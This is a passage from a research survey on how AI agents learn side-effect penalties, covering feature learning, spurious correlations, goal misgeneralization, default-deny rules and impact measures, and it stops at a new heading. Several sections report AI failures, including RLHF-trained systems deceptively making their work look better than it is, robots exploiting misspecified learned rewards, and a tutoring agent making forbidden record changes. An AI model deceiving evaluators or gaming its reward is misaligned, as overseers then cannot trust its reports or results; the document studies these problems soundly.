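People can add a missing feature once they know what it is. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that lets users do this in ordinary language. If a user tells a robot carrying coffee not to spill it on the laptop, a language model checks whether the robot's existing features cover the instruction. If they don't, it writes code to compute a new one, such as distance to the laptop. The robot then learns from demonstrations how much weight to give the feature.

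In a simulated navigation task where the only problem was a missing feature, a robot using FLEX did as well as one with the right preferences, scoring 1.00 on a scale from worst to best possible behaviour. The robot scored 0.64 when the language model was asked to rewrite the whole feature list at once. Twelve people tried FLEX on a simulated robot arm and rated it better than an earlier system, which could only add features, at understanding what they meant and avoiding unintended consequences.

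The robot in these tests already had the position of each object. The system can add a feature that the penalty left out, but not one that no sensor measures, such as the age of an antique rug. Someone also has to notice the problem. The participants saw the robot's planned movement beside the ideal one, but an owner at home may notice only after the robot has spilled coffee on a laptop.

Another option is to leave the agent alone and change its surroundings. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping. The agent plans its task as usual and shares some sample runs. A person, or a program in that role, uses them to estimate the harm. If the harm is above a tolerance, that person picks the change with the greatest

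reduction in penalty − cost of the change

and the agent plans again. If the agent can no longer finish its task within the slack, the change is undone.

In box-pushing, the list had 24 possible changes, such as covering the rug, removing it or moving a vase into a corner. The designer found a change that prevented all the harm after seeing at most five sample runs. In a driving problem with potholes, the designer could fill them or lower speed limits. Trying all the changes prevented all the harm after ten sample runs, but considering only four of them prevented just some of it.

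The researchers also trained an agent with feedback, and it did not reduce harm in either problem. The box-pushing problem was an unfair test of feedback because they set the slack to zero, which ruled out any longer route. In the driving problem, the agent had a slack of 25 percent, and the researchers attribute its failure to its limited state description.

An agent that doesn't represent the rug will take the same route after the owner removes it, so removing it can't disrupt the agent's plan. Moving the rug off that route protects it only as long as the route stays the same, whereas covering it protects it on any route. Neither change teaches the agent anything, and the owner has to start again in the next room. The method also needs someone who knows what counts as harm and controls the environment. A delivery company, for example, can't fill every pothole in a city.

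### When the person cannot see the effect either

Blind-spot detection assumes that the person giving feedback sees the true state, and the other remedies need someone to notice the harm. Suppose the owner watches through a camera, and a sofa hides half of the rug. The owner gives a penalty of 10 to pushes on the visible half but 0 to every push behind the sofa, because those look fine. If the robot's location is among the inputs, the model learns to predict no penalty behind the sofa. The planner will then send the box there, and more feedback of the same kind will reinforce the mistake.

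*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's ratings of their behaviour. It proves that ratings based on partial observations can lead to deceptive behaviour, in which the system makes its work look better than it is. They can also lead to overjustification, in which the system sacrifices some of the work to make the rest more visible. The paper proposes modelling what the evaluator could see, so that the owner's approval would count as evidence mainly about the visible half of the rug. This improved performance in small proof-of-concept experiments, but the analysis assumes that the designer knows what the evaluator believes.

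Recent work on tutoring agents shows how often a reviewer can miss such effects. In *Learning What to Change*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a language model three times on each of 60 tutoring tasks, in a workspace with student files, progress records and reminders. In one task, a student asks for help with conditional probability. The agent writes a good handout but also logs a learning event, which automatically updates the student's profile even though the student has done no work. A judge of the teaching content passed 169 of the 180 runs, but 77 of those (46 percent) failed because of wrong changes to the records, skipped steps or other side effects.

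A rule about the logging tool alone wouldn't solve this. Logging is required after a student submits new work, wrong during an explanation, and redundant if the attempt is already on record. A penalty that depended only on the tool call would average over these cases, as the robot's model averaged over rug and tiles.

Wang and colleagues instead compared the saved records before and after every tool call and trained the agent with this reward:

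R = (1 − C)(0.35T + 0.35P + 0.30J)

T measures whether the agent made the required changes, P whether it worked in the right order, and J the quality of the teaching. C is 1 if the agent made any forbidden change and 0 otherwise, so a single forbidden change cancels the whole reward. After training, 14 percent of the runs with acceptable content failed the other checks, down from 46 percent. The agent had become better at leaving records alone than at judging when to change them. It got all 30 explanation runs right, up from 13, but succeeded in only 12 of 30 runs that called for selective updates to the student's profile.

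The test tasks were new, but they came from the same 11 categories and used the same 16 tools as the training tasks. The checks also followed rules written for each task and covered only the stores in the workspace. An email sent to a parent, for example, would leave no trace in those stores.

Some side effects are changes in what people believe, so they don't show up in any record. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extended a method for avoiding physical side effects to some of these cases. Suppose a robot knocks over a "Wet Floor" sign. The sign is undamaged and the floor is no wetter, but the next person to come in doesn't know the floor is slippery. To cover this effect, a penalty based on the state of the room would have to include who can see the sign and what they would conclude without it.

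An agent could inspect more before it acts to reduce its ignorance, but inspection can have side effects too. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests language-model agents on "trap reads", in which looking at something removes an option the agent needs later and can't restore during the task. Existing side-effect tests for such agents mostly cover actions that change something, and they treat an unnecessary look as, at worst, a wasted step.

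## Penalties attached to the wrong features or the wrong level of detail

A penalty can also be wrong even when its inputs include everything that matters. If two features always occurred together in training, the feedback can't show which of them people mind, so how the penalty is divided between them depends on the fitting procedure. Researchers call a feature spurious if it accompanied harm during training but does not cause it.

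### The blue vase

Suppose a household robot learned its penalty in a home where every vase was blue and nothing else was. Breaking a vase cost 10, and knocking over anything else cost nothing. The model has two yes-or-no inputs and gives each a weight:

penalty = b × blue + v × vase

Both inputs are 1 in every harmful example and 0 in every harmless one, so any weights with b + v = 10 fit the feedback perfectly, including (b, v) = (0, 10), (10, 0) and (20, −10). A common tie-breaker is to choose the weights with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution, which gives b = 5 and v = 5. Gradient descent, the usual way of training such a model in small steps, reaches the same answer if both weights start at zero, because each blue vase raises them equally.

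In the next home, a red vase stands on the direct route, and a detour around it lowers the task reward by 7. The robot subtracts predicted penalties from the task reward. It predicts a penalty of 5 for breaking the vase, so it breaks the vase instead of taking the detour, although the true penalty is 10. A blue cushion lies further on, and nobody minds if the robot knocks it over. The model predicts a penalty of 5 for that too, so the robot will needlessly take any detour that lowers the reward by less than 5 to protect the cushion.

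Another thousand judgements about blue vases would not change the weights, and a test on other rooms in the first home would show no errors. Asking the owner about one red vase would show whether the penalty is for vases or for the colour blue. If the owner puts the penalty at 10, then v = 10 and b = 0, and the cushion is no longer protected. An answer of 0 would mean that the penalty was for the colour.

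But that depends on which inputs the model has. Suppose it also has an input for "red", with weight r. The feedback then requires b + v = 10 and r + v = 10, and the minimum-norm solution is v = 6.67 and b = r = 3.33. A green vase would get a penalty of 6.67, slightly less than the reward the robot would lose by taking the detour, so the robot would break it. Asking about the blue cushion as well fixes this, because an answer of 0 makes b = 0, so v = 10 and r = 0. In general, a linear model with n features that have always occurred together needs n − 1 more answers, each about a different combination. If the person is sure that exactly one feature matters, the robot can halve the candidates with each question, so three questions are enough for eight features.

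The robot also has to refit the model to all its feedback. If it starts from its old weights of 5 and 5 and trains only on the red vase, the weight on "vase" rises to 10, but the weight on "blue" stays at 5 because a red vase isn't blue. The robot still protects the cushion, and it now overestimates the penalty for a blue vase at 15.

### High accuracy, bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this problem in rewards learned from comparisons. A person, or here a program standing in for one, sees two runs and says which is better. The model then learns a reward r for which the probability of preferring run B to run A is

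exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The researchers used three simulated tasks in which a robot arm reaches for a target, feeds a patient or scratches a patient's itch. The reward model had every input that the true reward depends on, along with irrelevant ones such as the robot's joint angles. It learned from 52,326 comparisons. The researchers then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

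| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards were higher for the failing robots than for the successful ones, so poor training of the robots did not cause the failures. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher rewards in the data, and the spinning arm moved faster than any example in the data. In the feeding task, most runs had approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth. That difference keeps decreasing after the spoon passes the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

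Removing the irrelevant inputs helped a lot in the reaching task. It didn't help with feeding, because the model was incorrectly using an input it needed, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. A larger network matched the true reward more closely on the training states but less closely on the states the trained robot later visited. Penalizing the robot for leaving the training data made performance even worse. The exception was a simulated running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, where the learned reward was roughly right with 7,140 or more comparisons.

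These were task rewards. The damage may be smaller with a side-effect penalty, because the agent also has a task to do, which limits how far it will go to find low penalties. But accuracy on held-out feedback would be just as poor a guide, because it is averaged over situations like those in the data, while a planner searches for the plan with the lowest score and so tends to find situations where the penalty is wrongly low.

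A more recent experiment closely resembles the blue vase example. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained models to prefer runs in which a robot arm handles the larger of two cubes. In each training task the larger cube always had the same colour, and in the test the colours were swapped. With camera images as input, accuracy for pulling the cube fell from 100 to 5 percent, so the model had learned almost nothing but colour. Accuracy for picking up the cube fell from 83 to 17 percent. When the models received the simulator's description of the scene instead of images, accuracy for picking fell from 98 to 54 percent, and accuracy for pushing hardly fell. The form of the input can therefore influence which of two confounded features a model uses.

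### Learning the wrong goal from a correct score

An agent trained with a correct penalty can still learn to avoid the wrong things. Some agents consult the penalty function whenever they plan, but others use it only to train a neural network, which then chooses actions on its own. If every vase in training is blue, the network can get a perfect score by avoiding blue objects. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

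*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examined how many exceptions the training data must contain to prevent this. In one of its games, a mouse in a maze earns a point for reaching a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in a share α of the training mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most α points on average. Training never finds an exactly optimal policy, so if α is smaller than the shortfall allowed in training, the trained mouse may still always run to the corner.

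They proved that minimax regret, a different training objective, rules this out if training works as intended. Regret is the best score achievable in a maze minus the score the agent gets. A second program, the adversary, searches for the mazes where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. The mouse that runs to the corner has high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so such mazes become common in its training.

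Ordinary training on random mazes went wrong unless exceptions made up about 10 percent of the mazes in two games, or 1 percent in a third. All the regret-based methods worked with 1 percent exceptions in the corner game. The strongest one could edit mazes and used the best achievable score in each. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one maze in 100,000. But when it estimated the best score from the agent's own experience, it did worse than ordinary training in a more complex game with keys and chests.

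Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the score is correct in the rare mazes, but a learned penalty may be wrong there. Under the faulty penalty, the robot loses 5 points for breaking the red vase and 7 for taking the detour, so a robot that breaks the vase has no regret, and the adversary would not choose that room. The method therefore can't correct a bad penalty, though it can stop a network from learning the wrong lesson from a good one.

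In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Brown and Young studied which features agents learn. They trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, some with one goal and some with two goals in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs and 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it went to first.

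Shape usually influenced agents more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence and black, the colour of the maze walls, the weakest. Agents also still valued features of their first goal after training on the second. If both goals were red, for example, the value of red grew, while the new shape gained much less value than it would have without the earlier training.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model in which each feature has a value and training shifts the values just enough for the agent to pursue its current goal. The same calculation split the blue vase's penalty into 5 and 5, but here more salient features take a larger share. In the fitted model, each point of value that training adds to a red cross adds 0.67 to a green cross and 0.29 to a red plus sign. The model has 57 adjustable parameters and correctly predicts which object an agent prefers in 79 to 88 percent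 of clear-cut cases, depending on how one counts runs that reach neither object.

The agents all had the same kind of network, and each training sequence was run with only one random seed. Agents favoured shape over colour in these mazes but colour over size in the cube experiments, so designers can't count on a general ranking of features. The effect of earlier training is more worrying for penalties. Suppose a robot has already learned, from a set of blue porcelain plates, to give everything blue a penalty of 10. It then predicts the correct penalty for blue vases from the start, so their labels give it nothing to correct. The weight on "vase" stays at zero, and the robot would assign no penalty to breaking a red vase.

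### This vase, or anything fragile

Colour is plainly the wrong feature for a vase, but several reasonable ones fit the same feedback. When an owner objects to the robot breaking a blue glass vase, the penalty could apply to this particular vase, to all vases, to fragile things or to anything that belongs to somebody. These levels of abstraction agree about the vase itself. They disagree about other objects that the robot might knock over:

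| New object | Does anyone mind? | This vase | All vases | Fragile things | Owned things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red glass vase | Yes | Miss | Right | Right | Right |
| Plastic vase | No | Right | False alarm | Right | False alarm |
| Wine glass | Yes | Miss | Miss | Right | Right |
| Open tin of paint | Yes | Miss | Miss | Miss | Right |
| Cracked jar put out for collection | No | Right | Right | False alarm | Right |
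| Bird's egg on the balcony | Yes | Miss | Miss | Right | Miss |

The narrowest rule never protects anything unnecessarily, but the original vase is the only thing that matters that it does protect. Broader rules protect more of what matters, along with some things that don't need it. Combining them still gets some rows wrong, since "fragile and owned" misses the bird's egg and "fragile or owned" protects the plastic vase and the cracked jar.

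A linear model with an input for each level would spread the penalty over all four levels. After feedback about the blue vase alone, the minimum-norm weights are 2.5 each. The red vase is a vase, fragile and owned, so its penalty is 7.5. That is more than the detour's 7, so the robot takes the detour. The wine glass gets only 5, so the robot breaks it. The pattern is at least sensible, because the penalty shrinks as objects become less similar to the blue vase.

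Suppose the owner then adds, truthfully, that knocking over a cushion is harmless. The cushion is owned but not fragile, so the weight on "owned" drops to zero and the other three weights rise to 3.33. The penalty for the red vase falls from 7.5 to 6.67, and the robot breaks it. The correct answer about the cushion made the robot more dangerous to vases because part of their penalty came from "owned", which was the wrong level of detail.

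The right level of detail may also be hard for a model to learn from raw measurements. In the scratching task, Tien and colleagues supplied the tool's position, previous position and force, which together determine whether a scratch has occurred. More data and larger networks did not help, but performance improved sharply when they added a single input indicating whether the robot had scratched the itch. By analogy, a robot that records the material and thickness of every object has enough information to work out fragility, but it may never learn to do so from a few dozen answers.

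### Finding examples that separate the features

An agent can look for questions that separate confounded features, as the question about the red vase did. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested this in six small grid worlds. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. Good runs end with the agent standing still at the goal, so calm water predicts success, and a model can learn to reward calm water anywhere. In another, the agent has to fetch a key. Most keys are yellow in training, but they can be any colour in the test.

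Their method ranks recorded runs from best to worst and picks the next run to ask about by estimating how much its place in the ranking would reveal about the reward model. In a task with a row of lava, the resulting agents earned 17.7 on average, compared with 8.7 for agents whose designers chose comparisons in the standard way. The standard method's average combines agents that learned the real goal with agents that learned the spurious one. In the key task the gain was small, 11.5 compared with 10.6. Two established methods for choosing informative comparisons often did no better than the standard one. Each method was tested only five times, so the statistical evidence is modest.

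The method can only generate questions about recorded runs. In the worlds where the test levels broke the usual pairing of features, about 10 percent of the training levels already broke it too. If the recordings contain no red vase, no rule for selecting among them can produce a question about one. The agent would have to imagine a red vase and describe it to the owner, or bring a real one home.

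Designers can also vary the training environments so that spurious features stop predicting harm. In the cube experiments, the larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two, so colour alone did not identify the larger cube across all four. Training on all four tasks raised accuracy with swapped colours from 17 to 53 percent for picking and from 5 to 59 percent for pulling. Training on only picking and pushing, in which the larger cubes had opposite colours, left accuracy for picking at 17 percent.

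Varying the training examples helps only with the features that designers think to vary. A team that trains its robot with vases of every colour may still put them all on tables, and the robot may then learn that things on the floor are safe to break.

### Asking people for the reason

A person who objects to a broken vase usually knows why, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't record the reason. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues attached a reason, such as "the cube is larger", to each comparison between two runs. Their method turns each run and each reason into a vector (a list of numbers), then splits the run's vector into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder. Training pushes the first part to account for the preference and the remainder to contribute equally to both runs.

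With reasons, the model trained on images from all four tasks reached 96 to 100 percent accuracy after the colours were swapped. In a smaller experiment without images, a model given reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons reached 78 percent on picking, compared with 54 percent without any reasons. But a program wrote the reasons, and they always named the true cause. Each task description also already mentioned the larger cube. If an owner only says "be careful with my things", the robot still has to choose the level of detail at which to apply the penalty.

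Sometimes the robot has no feature that corresponds to the reason for a person's correction. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) lets people teach the missing feature by moving the robot's arm. In the main example, the robot carries a cup of coffee over a laptop and a person pushes the arm aside. If the robot estimates that its existing features explain the push badly, it asks for "feature traces". To give one, the person puts the arm directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels safe. The person then repeats this from other heights and in other directions.

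Each trace is a sequence of states in which the feature steadily decreases, so every pair of states in it is a labelled comparison. A trace of 39 states, the average in the tests, provides 741 comparisons. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons. The robot then uses the original push again to work out how much weight to give the feature.

Bobu and colleagues compared this method with learning the whole reward from demonstrations, in three tasks with a real robot arm. They measured errors at 10,000 positions, many of them far from the training data. Their method came closer to the true reward with any amount of data, even though the demonstrations contained more states. After the researchers gave it more traces, it also learned to keep away from a laptop placed where none had stood during training. In a simulator, 12 people new to the method taught features almost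 as well as the researchers did. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach so that people can teach each feature separately before they demonstrate how to trade them off.

The participants all had a technical background and knew which feature they had to teach. A laptop's surroundings are also easier to teach than comfort or sentimental value. Spurious features were a problem here too. The network performed poorly when it received both positions and orientations, so the researchers gave it only one or the other.

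In the blue vase example, the method can fail before the robot asks for a new feature, because it asks only when its existing features don't explain what the person did. If the robot's only feature is "blue", that feature fully explains every objection in the first home, so the robot would have no reason to ask about vases until it had already broken a red one.

### Letting a language model choose the features

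Robots can use the general knowledge in language models to identify which features matter, without waiting for an owner to explain. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a task description and asked whether each type of object and each colour was relevant. Their system then blanked out everything irrelevant in the robot's view before the robot learned from demonstrations. For example, if the task calls for "something to drink water out of", the language model has to pick out suitable containers from 29 kinds of object and ignore most of the 81 colours and textures.

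Robots trained this way performed better than robots trained by ordinary imitation when the researchers changed the objects' textures or added distracting objects. They also handled new category words. For example, a robot that had learned to fetch a tomato or an apple could respond to a request for a fruit. This helps with choosing a level of abstraction, because a word such as "fragile" can cover objects that no demonstration included. In simulation, however, the system received perfect outlines and names for every object. On a real robot, most failures came from a captioning program that could not describe the camera images.

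Blanking out parts of the robot's input is risky if the language model makes a mistake. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) keeps the whole input instead. A language model marks which parts matter for an instruction, and during training the system randomly changes the other parts and penalizes the reward model if its output changes. In the vase example, marking colour as irrelevant would push the weight on "blue" towards 0 and the weight on "vase" towards 10, with no need to ask about a red vase.

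The method was tested on a robot arm that hands over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. It did up to 15 percent better than earlier methods that learn rewards from language and demonstrations, and needed up to 4.7 times less data. It can also use vague instructions. If someone says only "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and infers what the person was avoiding. If several interpretations fit, the system trains on all of them.

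The marks reflect what people generally care about, which may differ from what a particular owner cares about. If the blue vases are a family collection and the red one came free with a bunch of flowers, colour matters to the owner. A system that treats colour as irrelevant will protect the red vase unnecessarily, and training will push the model to disregard evidence that colour matters.

Like any model that keeps only what the task needs, Peng and colleagues' method can remove objects that a side-effect penalty should protect. In one of their tasks, the robot sweeps a block without touching a pan, and the pan stays visible because the instruction mentions it. If the instruction were only "sweep the block", the system would treat the pan as a distractor and remove it from view before the robot could learn to avoid it. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) extends the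 method by also basing the abstraction on the person's preferences, which could keep the pan in view if the system knows that someone doesn't want it touched. Peng and colleagues also tested a version that gives the robot both the original and edited images. This version was also more robust than ordinary imitation, and it keeps the pan visible, so a penalty can still apply to it.

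## Default rules for effects nobody has judged

A fitted penalty function assigns a penalty value to wet varnish even if nobody has judged varnish, and that value can depend on an arbitrary feature such as a surface code. Designers can avoid this by deciding in advance how the agent should treat effects nobody has judged. They can forbid such effects, allow them, or penalize them by some general measure of disruption.

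### Forbidding what nobody has allowed

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) formalizes default-deny. It describes the world as a list of features, such as whether each door is open and where each box stands. The agent knows that it may change some features, called free, and must never change others, called locked. It doesn't know whether it may change the rest, called unknown, so it treats them as locked until a person says otherwise.

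Their planner works with occupancies. The occupancy x(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The planner looks for the occupancies with the highest total task reward,

Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

where r(s, a) is the task reward for one such action. The occupancies must fit the way the world moves from state to state, and x(s, a) must be 0 in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value. This is a constraint, not a penalty.

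In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. It has been told that it may change its own position and the switch, but not whether it may change the carpet, the boxes or the doors. The quickest route crosses the carpet and dirties it. All the other routes go through a closed inner door, and some also require moving a box that may contain something fragile.

| Route, fastest first | What it changes | Before any answers | If the robot may open the inner door |
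|---|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Past the first box | First box, inner door | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Past the second box | Second box, inner door | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Around all the boxes | Inner door | Forbidden | Permitted |

Until it gets answers, the robot can't take any of these routes. If the model includes a wait action, standing in its corner breaks no rule, so the optimal permitted plan may be to do nothing. Permission to open the door would make only the slowest route available.

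The experiments don't measure how often default-deny would leave the robot with no permitted route, which is the rule's main drawback. Zhang and his co-authors placed ten carpets at random on a 6 by 6 grid, 1,500 times, but they always kept the left column and the top row clear so that the robot had at least one permitted route. This was reasonable for their purpose of comparing ways to choose questions.

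Default-deny in this form also does not generalize. For most of the paper, Zhang and colleagues assume that an answer about one feature reveals nothing about any other, so a robot with permission to cross 99 carpets still has to treat the hundredth as forbidden. They note that if all boxes are guaranteed to have the same status, the robot needs to ask about only one. But somebody has to supply that guarantee, and it would be false if one box held books and the next held wine glasses.

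### A rule that needs a complete list

The rule covers only features listed in the robot's model. It protects a carpet nobody has judged because someone has already identified carpets as things that can get dirty. If the model has no entry for a floor's finish, the planner lets the robot push a box through wet varnish, because doing so changes no locked or unknown feature. A default-deny rule therefore allows changes to anything the designers forgot to represent.

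The rule also applies no matter who changed a feature. If the owner walks across the carpet in muddy boots, every later state has a dirty carpet, so the planner has to rule out all of them, even those in which the robot stands still. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming a deterministic world in which only the robot acts.

Permissions can also be more flexible. The robot might be allowed to open a door if it closes the door before finishing, or to move a box only a short distance. Each such condition needs its own entry, and in the worst case the planner has to consider as many combinations as there are states.

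Another version of default-deny works with kinds of change instead of a fixed list of features. Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, calls it whitelisting in *Worrying about the Vase* (2018). The agent divides what it sees into objects and keeps a probability for each thing an object might be. It also has examples of acceptable changes, for instance from videos. If an action shifts probability from "vase" to "shards" and no example shows that change, the agent receives a penalty proportional to the shift, even if nobody has mentioned vases.

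In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, an agent with a whitelist reached its goals without side effects at reasonable levels of sensor noise, while the same kind of learner without a whitelist broke more than 80 vases. However, the simulation supplied the object classes, so the test covered new layouts but not new kinds of object. Whitelisting is also less strict than Zhang and colleagues' rule, because an unlisted change reduces the agent's reward but is not forbidden. The agent can therefore still act when every plan has some unlisted effect.

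### Why finer features block more

A commenter on the post asked how whitelisting would handle coloured tiles. If the agent distinguishes tiles by colour, permission to paint any tile requires separate entries for red to blue, blue to red and so on. With n colours that is n(n − 1) entries, or 20 for five colours. The 81 colours and textures in the experiments of Peng and colleagues would need 6,480, more than any set of demonstrations will show.

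The commenter pointed out that if this were fixed by generalizing from a few colour changes to the rest, an agent controlling traffic lights might treat permission to turn a red light green as permission to turn a green light red. TurnTrout replied that he might have to accept the problem, and that he didn't see how to expect reasonable generalization here. A version that measures similarity between changes would lower the penalty for painting other tiles after one example, though not to zero. It would presumably also lower the penalty for making the wrong change to the traffic light.

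The same problem affects ordinary actions, because one action changes many small things at once. Pushing a box also disturbs dust, scuffs the floor and drains the battery. Suppose an action changes m features, and the agent has permission for each with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that it has permission for all of them is 0.95 to the power m, which is 60 percent for 10 features, 8 percent for 50 and less than 1 percent for 100. Real permissions are not independent, so the probability would fall more slowly than this, but describing an action's effects in more detail can only add ways for it to be forbidden.

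A coarse description can instead miss harmful effects. TurnTrout gives the example of passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive. This erases the data, but the object is still a hard drive, so a whitelist of object classes imposes no penalty. Another commenter noted that people drop or throw things where they can't get them back. A key thrown onto a roof would also incur no penalty, because its class hasn't changed.

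So designers who use default-deny have to decide how finely to define a change and how broadly each permission applies. Designers of software agents face the same choices. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions guards that grant each tool call only the access it needs, and others that block actions that are hard to reverse.

### Allowing what nobody has forbidden

Designers often use default-allow as an initial setting and hardly discuss it. The adaptive querying method of Anand and colleagues begins by labelling every action safe. This lets the robot work before it has any feedback, but an action keeps the safe label unless the classifier later detects a resemblance to something harmful.

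The method doesn't apply this default everywhere. When someone corrects the robot, the method marks every other action in that state as unacceptable, which amounts to default-deny for that state. The robot may therefore avoid a harmless left turn beside the rug because somebody once stopped it there, but still push its box through varnish because nobody has mentioned varnish.

Some methods that learn constraints from demonstrations also use default-allow, because they look for the smallest set of prohibitions that explains what people did. Suppose the quickest route takes 8 steps across a rug, and the person takes 12 steps around it. A prohibition against stepping on the rug is enough to explain the detour. No quicker route crossed any varnish, so a prohibition against stepping on varnish would explain nothing more, and the method allows stepping on it.

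Choosing the smallest set of prohibited squares keeps the robot useful when it gets a new task. Prohibiting every square the person didn't step on would explain the demonstration just as well, as would any set in between, but a robot under that full prohibition could only copy the person's route. Choosing the smallest set does assume that people would have shown the robot every danger.

### When to act on an unjudged effect

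Without an answer from a person, an agent can still compare what it expects to gain with what it expects to damage. Suppose an action has a benefit B and would do harm H with probability p. The agent expects to gain B − pH by acting and nothing by holding back, so it should act only if

B > pH

or equivalently if p is below B/H. With B = 10 and H = 200, the threshold is 5 percent. Default-deny amounts to assuming that p is above the threshold for every unjudged effect, and default-allow to assuming that it is below.

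The formula also gives the cost of choosing the wrong default. If the agent always holds back, it loses B whenever the effect would have been harmless, which is (1 − p)B on average. If it always acts, it loses H − B whenever the effect is harmful, or p(H − B) on average. For B = 10 and H = 200:

| Probability of harm | Average loss from default-deny | Average loss from default-allow |
|---|---|---|
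| 1% | 9.9 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 20% | 8.0 | 38.0 |

The loss from default-deny cannot exceed 10 here, while the loss from default-allow grows with the probability of harm. This is the best argument for default-deny where harms are large. But where almost everything is harmless, as in most of a warehouse, the robot very often gives up nearly the whole benefit of an action under default-deny.

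B is the advantage over the next best plan, not the value of the whole task. If a detour around the unfamiliar object loses only 3 points, B is 3 and the threshold drops to 1.5 percent. A cautious default therefore loses few points in an open hall but many in a narrow corridor.

The harms of a plan also add up. An effect with a 1 percent chance of doing 200 points of harm has an expected harm of 2, well below a benefit of 10. A plan with 20 such effects has an expected harm of 40, and the agent should reject it. An agent that compares each effect separately with the full benefit would accept all 20 and carry out the plan.

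Estimating p and H is the hard part for an effect nobody has judged, and the estimates matter most for rare disasters. A 0.1 percent chance of 20,000 points of harm adds 20 points of expected harm, which alone is enough to rule out the action, and a household could not plausibly give enough feedback to show whether the true chance is 0.1 percent or 0.01 percent. The rule also treats a certain loss of 2 points and a 1 percent chance of losing 200 as equally bad, which an owner might not.

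### Penalizing lost options

A general impact measure is a third kind of default. It penalizes an effect according to how much the effect alters what the agent could do later, without any human judgement about the particular object. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, build theirs from the states an agent can reach. Write R(x; y) for how easily it can get from state x to state y. In a predictable world R is γ to the power N, where N is the number of steps on the quickest route and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If there is no route, R is 0. The penalty in state s is then

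(1/|S|) Σ max( R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

where the sum runs over all states y, |S| is the number of states, and b is a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The agent pays for every state that has become harder to reach than it would have been.

Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could still return to its starting state. Breaking one vase makes that impossible, so breaking more adds no penalty. Relative reachability only partly corrects this. In a room with ten vases, each intact or broken, and with γ set to 1, any given vase is intact in half of all states. Breaking it makes those states unreachable and incurs a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second vase raises the total to 0.75, and a third raises it to 0.875. Each vase adds half as much as the one before, so the tenth adds about 0.001.

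The calculation would be the same if the first object were an antique or a jam jar. The penalty for dirtying a rug would be zero if the robot could clean it again and 0.5 if it couldn't, however little anybody cared about the rug. The measure ranks effects by whether the robot can undo them, so it reflects people's priorities only where the two happen to agree. Krakovna and her co-authors suggest weighting the states, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, but learned weights would again have to generalize to new objects.

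Attainable utility preservation replaces reachable states with goals. The designer picks some auxiliary reward functions, often at random, and penalizes the agent for changing how well it could do on them. For n auxiliary rewards the penalty is

(λ/n) Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) |

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the best expected score on auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, "nothing" stands for doing nothing, and λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. The hope is that an action which spoils many random goals also spoils the things people want, and that one which leaves the random goals alone does little damage.

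*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argues that such options matter because people will probably want the agent to do something else in the same room later. For example, the agent can't put flowers in a vase it has broken. The proposed method therefore rewards the agent for being able to complete a hypothetical second task, drawn at random from all possible goal states. Like the uniform average over states, this gives a useless goal as much weight as a valuable one.

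*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that both future tasks and attainable utility preservation protect what the agent can still do, which may differ from what people can still do. If a robot stores its owner's house keys in its own compartment, it loses almost nothing, because it can put them back at any time, but the owner can't get into the house.

### Compared with what?

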